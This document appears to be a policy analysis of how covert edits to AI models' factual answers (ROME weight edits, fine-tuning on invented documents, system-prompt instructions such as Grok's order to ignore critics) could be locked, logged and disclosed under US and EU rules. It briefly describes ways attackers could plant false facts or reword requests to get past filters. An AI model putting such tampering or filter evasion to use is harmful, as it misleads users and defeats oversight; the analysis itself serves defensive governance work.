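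Edits to an open-weight model are hard to control mainly because the model is a file on somebody else's computer. ROME edits a model by adding one matrix to another, and nothing can stop people from doing that to their own copy. The developer would have to arrange the weights so that almost any useful change made without a key damaged the model. Even then, an attacker could test thousands of edits in private until one worked, or train an unprotected model to imitate the protected one. Attackers could also leave the weights alone and put the false claim in the system prompt. The mask that Holmov and colleagues used to block ROME edits comes closest to this kind of protection, but anyone with the weights can remove it.

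A successful lock would also create problems. If the key leaked, the developer couldn't change the lock on copies that people had already downloaded. Honest outsiders would also lose the ability to correct a model. Perplexity, for example, would have needed a key from DeepSeek to make R1 1776. The lock would give the original developer more control over what every copy outputs, but wouldn't prevent the developer from making covert edits.

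### Which measures are in use

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Review, testing and logs for changes to certified US government cloud services | Compulsory, with stricter rules for higher classes |
| The same controls for individual factual answers | Proposal |
| Signatures on open-weight models | In use at NVIDIA and some other publishers |
| Automatic signature checks when a server downloads a model | Available, but checking is still mostly manual |
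| Exact reproduction of compressed copies | Works in tests, but publishers don't record enough |
| Certificates for training | Proof of concept |
| Badges for declared edits | Proposal |
| Editing only with a private key | Proposal without a method |

The compulsory rules in the first row probably wouldn't catch many political edits, because FedRAMP sorts changes by their effect on security. A company that adds a model to an approved AI service has to notify its customers within ten business days of finishing. But "normal fixes and improvements" need no notice, and a company could easily classify a new prompt line as one of these. The rules apply to companies that sell cloud services, so they also wouldn't directly cover an agency that rewrites its own chatbot's instructions.

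### Costs of keeping records

Delay is the most obvious drawback. FedRAMP requires 30 business days' notice, or about six weeks, before the largest changes. Such a wait would be indefensible if a model were falsely accusing someone of murder. A company could set different time limits for different requests, such as a few hours for a false claim about a private person, a day for a changed fact and several weeks for a dispute. It could also prepare standard tests for routine edits, since every change of office-holder raises much the same questions.

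Records also contain personal data. A complaint like Arve Hjalmar Holmen's includes the complainant's name and the false accusation, and an append-only log would preserve both indefinitely. The company can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the log. But someone could work out a short entry by hashing guesses until one matches. A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly. To prevent this, the company can add a long, secret random number to each entry before hashing it. If the company later deletes the text and the number, the remaining hash reveals practically nothing, and the rest of the log still works.

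Deleting edit records too soon is also a risk. FedRAMP requires companies to keep their change notices for 12 months, but someone may discover a false answer years after the edit that caused it. A company should keep its edit records for at least as long as the model, or any model built from it, is in use.

A detailed record of edits can help people who want to misuse a model. Huynh and Hardouin published the code for their edit about the moon landing, along with a runnable notebook. This added little risk because ROME, the editing method they used, was already public. A list of the exact phrases that a company's filter blocks would be more useful to an abuser, who could reword a request to avoid them. A record of an unfixed error could also show people how to get a chatbot to repeat a false accusation. An auditor should be able to read such entries immediately, but the company can reasonably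 fix the problem before showing them to anyone else.

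## What users and the public must be told

No law in the United States or the European Union appears to require a company to tell users when it changes one of its model's factual answers. Some existing and proposed rules could still bring such a change to light, though their authors had other aims, such as stopping deceptive marketing. Three cases show how far each rule would go:

- Downloaded model: somebody takes an open-weight model, uses ROME to reverse one politician's position, and republishes it as a better tool for summarising news.
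- Company chatbot: a company's chatbot gets an instruction to ignore sources that criticise the owner, as Grok did in February 2025.
- Agency chatbot: a government agency runs a chatbot on a model it has bought and instructs it to stop saying who won an election. (Nobody has confirmed that this happened at America.gov.)

### The FTC's proposal on hidden steering

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) argued that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort outputs "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives".

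The statement doesn't appear to be final. The official notice, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), has no effective date, and on 29 November Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still described it as proposed. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC interprets an existing law. It would create no new duties, and a court could disagree with the FTC's interpretation.

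Under that law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their decisions. The FTC argues that AI companies have told the public, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer they can. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the marketing the statement quotes, including xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". Consumers trust these claims, and the statement cites a figure that over 90% of users don't check answers further. By this reasoning, a company that secretly gives its system a different aim breaks a promise its customers rely on.

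Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that this theory covers companies' claims about their models, not the models' answers. A company could legally sell a chatbot with a political slant as long as it was open about the slant.

A developer's reason for steering a model does not affect whether the steering is deceptive. The best-known example in the FTC's proposed policy statement is a developer that trains a model to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* lists other possible reasons, including public pressure over politically sensitive answers, the developer's own policy preferences, and state law.

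Errors that come from a model's technical limits don't count as steering. That exemption is sensible, but it gives anyone who plants a false fact an easy excuse, because a single wrong answer looks the same whether it was planted or accidental. The FTC would need the company's edit records to tell the difference, and a policy statement can't make companies keep those records.

#### What counts as adequate disclosure

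A company can avoid liability by telling users what its system prioritizes over accuracy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026), a notice "buried in terms of service" or a single notice that later marketing obscures may not be enough. The further a system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be.

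The law firm Steptoe quotes the statement's example of a disclosure, which says that a system is "designed to produce outputs that prioritize certain objectives over what users request". A Grok user would learn almost nothing from that wording alone, because it leaves out the objective and the subject. A useful notice would read: "We have told Grok to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation."

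Of the three cases, the company chatbot fits the proposal best. xAI advertised Grok as truth-seeking while an instruction made it disregard evidence on one subject. The proposal is harder to apply to the downloaded model. Arnold & Porter expect the policy to cover companies that fine-tune or deploy somebody else's model, so a business that advertised the edited model as accurate could be liable. An anonymous uploader who promises nothing probably wouldn't be, and the FTC might never find them. The agency chatbot falls outside the policy because the law regulates businesses.

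#### Objections to the theory

In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), published by the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed supports several parts of the proposal, including its treatment of motives and buried disclaimers. But Sayyed argues that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are too vague to count as promises. The FTC would normally need surveys or similar evidence of what consumers took them to mean. The 90% figure shows that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about the system's aims.

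Sayyed also objects that the examples of steering all run in one political direction, while a footnote exempts some safety refusals and cybersecurity limits. The FTC's main evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts is one news report about an Anthropic employee's remarks. Grok's February instruction would have been stronger evidence of hidden steering because xAI admitted to it.

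"Accuracy" is also a difficult standard because it makes sense for a date or an election result but not for advice about a marriage. Sayyed would limit the policy to claims anyone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it was supposed to. This is a good suggestion because the policy would still cover an instruction to ignore certain sources, and the FTC wouldn't have to decide which side of a dispute is right.

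The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing with 20 other attorneys general, argues that even a model's unaltered outputs are not neutral, because developers shape them from the start by choosing the training data and fine-tuning the model. The attorneys general warn that companies might hesitate to correct errors if the FTC treated the unaltered answer as the accurate one. They add that developers may one day be able to prevent most hallucinations, and that leaving them in would then be a design choice.

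### The claim to override state laws

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's "truthful outputs". The order singled out Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which was meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. Colorado has since replaced it with a law on automated decisions that takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the FTC says in its statement that the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

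The FTC reasons that a company might distort accurate outputs to avoid liability for unequal results. If the company hid this, it would be deceiving its customers, and a state can't require what federal law forbids. State law is therefore "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

Sayyed and Moriarty both reply that a company can obey both laws by telling users what it has done. Colorado's law doesn't require secrecy. The FTC would then have to argue that the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. Moriarty notes that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called the doctrine behind that argument "incoherent" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

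*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, argues that the FTC can't override state laws with a policy statement, and asks it to withdraw this one. EPIC adds that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, so obeying it can't deceive them. This second argument goes too far, because a customer who expects a company to obey Colorado law may still not know how that law changes the model's answers. The objection about authority is stronger, and no court has yet accepted the FTC's theory.

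The dispute over Colorado's law matters to any state that wants companies to disclose edits, though the law itself has little to do with the three cases because it concerns decisions about people rather than facts about elections. The FTC's argument wouldn't block a disclosure law, because telling users about an edit doesn't deceive them.

A bill in Congress might block state disclosure rules for AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers, so they could probably require operators to publish their chatbots' instructions. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants to preserve any state law that protects people better than the bill would.

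### What AI vendors must tell the US government

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, told them how to apply the order in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo is in force until 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

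The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This makes the second principle partly a disclosure rule, like the FTC's proposal.

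Agencies must request four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, usually called a model card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

None of these has to mention a change to one answer. A model card describes a model in general terms, including its training and its scores on standard tests, and editing a fact barely changes those scores.

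An agency can ask for more, and the memo suggests that it may need to when the public will use the model. Optional disclosures include system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, the results of tests for political bias, and any prompts, filters or fine-tuning that a reseller has added to somebody else's model. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. But the memo tells agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable, so an agency would usually have to look for a fact edit by asking questions.

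Agencies can also ask what a vendor changed to comply with the regulations of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". A vendor might therefore have to reveal that it altered an answer to comply with Chinese or Colorado regulations, but this item doesn't cover changes made to satisfy the federal government.

If a federal agency bought Grok and used the optional list, xAI would have to give the agency the kind of instruction that caused trouble in February 2025. xAI wouldn't have to tell ordinary Grok users, because the memo doesn't require anyone to publish these documents. The memo also exempts models that agencies get under a free open-source licence, which could include the downloaded model. Agencies should check such models against the principles before using them, but the memo doesn't say how.

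### Whether the rules bind the agency itself

Suppose the General Services Administration (GSA) instructed America.gov to stop saying who won the 2020 presidential election. The memo requires the GSA to put the two principles into its contracts for new models. It doesn't clearly require the GSA to follow them when it writes its own prompt, and it doesn't require the GSA to publish that prompt.

The memo's main requirements are contract terms that bind the vendor, even though it applies to any language model an agency buys, however the agency will deploy or further modify it. The neutrality principle forbids "developers" to encode partisan judgements, and an agency that adds a sentence to Gemini's instructions hasn't developed Gemini. OMB evidently knew that agencies could do this, because the optional list of tools a vendor might provide includes "customizable system instructions". But OMB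 doesn't ask for a record of how an agency uses them.

Under the memo, agencies that build their own models should provide more documentation, including how staff can configure the controls. This part probably doesn't apply to America.gov, because the site runs on commercial models. It also doesn't require agencies to publish the documentation.

Complaints would also go to the wrong place, because the memo's feedback mechanism sends reports of biased answers to the vendor. Somebody who objected to America.gov's refusal could end up complaining to Google or xAI about an instruction that neither company wrote. The memo lets an agency cancel a vendor's contract for breaking the principles but provides no penalty for an agency that breaks them.

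This is a serious gap because the truth-seeking principle applies well here. A chatbot that refuses to give a certified election result is not prioritizing historical accuracy.

The Freedom of Information Act, a much older law, does apply to the GSA. Anyone can use it to ask a federal agency for its records, which should include a prompt that its staff wrote. Agencies normally have 20 working days to respond but often take far longer, and they can withhold some material, such as a vendor's trade secrets. Someone would also have to suspect that an instruction existed before requesting it, and might not see it until months after it mattered.

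### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Grok, and for products that use AI. Since August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to document how they trained and tested them, including what they designed each model to optimise for. They must show this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request and give some of it to businesses that build on the model, but they only have to publish a summary of the training data.

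A company that releases a model under a free open-source licence, with its weights public, is exempt from the first two duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk".

#### The computing threshold

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can also become a provider, with duties limited to the modification. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this usually happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out how much that was, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk.

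Fact edits come nowhere near this. ROME took about two seconds to edit GPT-2 XL on one graphics card, which could have performed fewer than 10¹⁵ operations in that time. A third of 10²³ is over 30 million times as many. Even fine-tuning on invented documents would fall far short. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. If each of the 80,000 texts that Slocum and colleagues used for one claim were 1,000 tokens long, training a model with 70 billion weights on them would take:

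6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is about a thousandth of the lowest threshold. The Commission had good reason to spare small developers the paperwork, and lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because any threshold low enough to cover a ROME edit would also cover almost every hobbyist who fine-tunes a model. The amount of computing used also doesn't show whether an edit is false or how many people will read the result.

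#### Tampering

Article 15(5) deals more directly with tampering. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs, and mentions poisoned training data and pre-trained components. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and for some decisions about public benefits, but usually not general chatbots.

The duty also doesn't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

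If an employer built a hiring tool on the downloaded model, Article 15(5) could eventually require the tool's provider to guard against the planted fact. The article wouldn't cover the other two cases, because a company or agency that changes its own prompt isn't an unauthorised third party. Even a rogue employee, like the one xAI blamed for Grok's "white genocide" posts, might not count as a third party.

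#### Prompts in the EU

The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models asks companies that sign it to give the AI Office a description of how each model should behave, including its system prompt. This is a promising start, because a regulator that has the original prompt can compare later versions with it. But the code is mainly about catastrophic risks, so a company would have little reason under it to report adding a sentence about its owner to the prompt, and users wouldn't see the report.

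The Act's definitions of provider and deployer include public authorities, so being part of a government wouldn't exempt a European agency. But the Act doesn't require agencies or companies to tell the public when an instruction changes. It does require chatbots to make clear that they are AI, but that doesn't explain to users why an answer changed.

### Voluntary disclosure

Published prompts are the most useful disclosure that companies currently offer, because they show the wording of instructions, which a general statement of aims cannot do. OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave. The ACLU (2026), a US civil liberties group, cites it in arguing that designing a model involves editorial choices. Readers can learn from the Model Spec that OpenAI wants balanced answers, but not whether someone recently added an exception.

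In the company chatbot case, a published prompt would show the instruction to ignore the owner's critics, as long as the company published every version. Neither xAI nor Anthropic has done that. An agency could also publish its prompt. America.gov replied to Axios that it could not share its internal instructions, which suggests that the GSA hasn't chosen to publish them.

A public promise could make voluntary disclosure partly enforceable in the United States. If a company advertises that it publishes all its chatbot's instructions and then leaves one out, that claim is false. The FTC could treat it as ordinary deception, without relying on its new theory or deciding whether any answer was biased. It would still have to show that the omission mattered to consumers.

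Change logs, which list updates to a product, can confirm that something changed on a certain date, as Together AI's did. But an entry such as "improved factual accuracy" could describe a corrected date or a political edit. A log is much more useful if it includes the old and new answers to the affected questions.

The "Edit Declaration Badge" that Youssef and colleagues propose would apply to the downloaded model. An honest publisher would list the changed fact on the model's page, where a developer choosing a model could read it. People using a chatbot built on that model would probably never see the page, so the proposal needs a second step, in which the deployer passes the declaration on to them.

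### The three cases compared

| Rule | Status | Downloaded model | Company chatbot | Agency chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC policy statement | Proposed | At most a general notice, if a business markets the model | A prominent notice that the chatbot puts another aim ahead of accuracy | Nothing |
| EO 14319 and M-26-04 | In force; memo expires in December 2027 | Nothing if the agency gets it under a free licence | The prompt, but only to a federal customer that asks | Nothing about the agency's own prompt |
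| US Freedom of Information Act | In force | Nothing | Nothing, unless an agency holds the company's prompt | The instruction, if somebody requests it and no exemption applies |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force; the code is voluntary | Nothing, since the edit takes too little computing | Perhaps an earlier prompt, to the AI Office | Nothing about the agency's own prompt |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Nothing to the public; a high-risk product's provider must guard against tampering | Nothing | Nothing |
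| Published prompts | Voluntary | Nothing about the weights | The instruction, if the company publishes every version | The instruction, if the agency publishes it |
| Edit Declaration Badge | Proposed | The changed fact, if the publisher is honest | Nothing | Nothing |

The public would see the actual instruction only if the prompt were published or a records request succeeded, and would learn of the edited fact only through an honest declaration. The mandatory rules mostly require general documents to be sent to governments. They cover the agency chatbot least, even though a government has more power over its citizens than a company has over its customers.

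### Notice, public log or report to a regulator

A notice beside the answer is the only disclosure that reaches users when they need it. It is easy to provide when a filter blocks a reply. America.gov could replace a vague refusal with "The GSA has told this service not to discuss election results", the date of the decision and a link to the official count. A product could also show a notice when a question concerns a subject in its prompt, though the software that matches questions to subjects would miss some matches.

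Notices work less well for fact edits, because a notice tied to the edited question wouldn't appear beside the related answers the edit damaged.

A link to the source is enough for a routine correction, such as a changed date. If every correction came with a notice, people would soon stop reading them. Notices are more valuable when the model refuses a factual question, when the subject is disputed, or when the deployer has an interest in the answer. Grok's instruction about Musk would have needed a notice because of the deployer's interest.

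US companies could challenge a compulsory notice under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to dictate what they say. Sayyed explains that the courts allow required disclosures in advertising if they are purely factual and uncontroversial. A notice such as "We told the chatbot to ignore these sources" should meet that standard, but "This chatbot is politically biased" probably wouldn't. Congress can order a federal agency to publish its own instructions without raising this problem.

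Fewer people would read a public log than a notice, but a log can include changes too small for a notice, and journalists and researchers can compare its entries over time. If xAI hadn't published the rest of Grok's prompts, Willison couldn't have shown that a line was missing from them. A log should also include test results for each change, since readers can't tell from the wording of a general instruction which answers it affects.

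A regulator can see parts of an edit record that shouldn't be public. It may also be able to demand the original files and question employees, which would help it find a fact edit that a company had left out of its log. But people who are still getting the altered answer won't learn about it from a confidential report, and they have to trust the regulator to act.

That trust is a particular problem when the government makes the change. Ferguson said the FTC's final policy would advance President Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, and Moriarty notes that the Commission has no members from the opposing party. If the GSA reported changes to America.gov's prompt only to the White House's budget office, one part of the administration would be checking another. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would be more independent.

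A public log makes more sense than a confidential report for an agency's chatbot. The agency has no competitors to hide its instructions from, and it can remove personal data and genuine security details before publishing the instructions. For a company's chatbot, a regulator could hold the complete record, and the public could see everything except personal data and genuine security details.

Disclosure requirements would not reliably bind someone who uploads an edited model under a false name. But a company that builds a product on a downloaded model can at least tell its users which model it chose, who published it and whether it matches a signed original.
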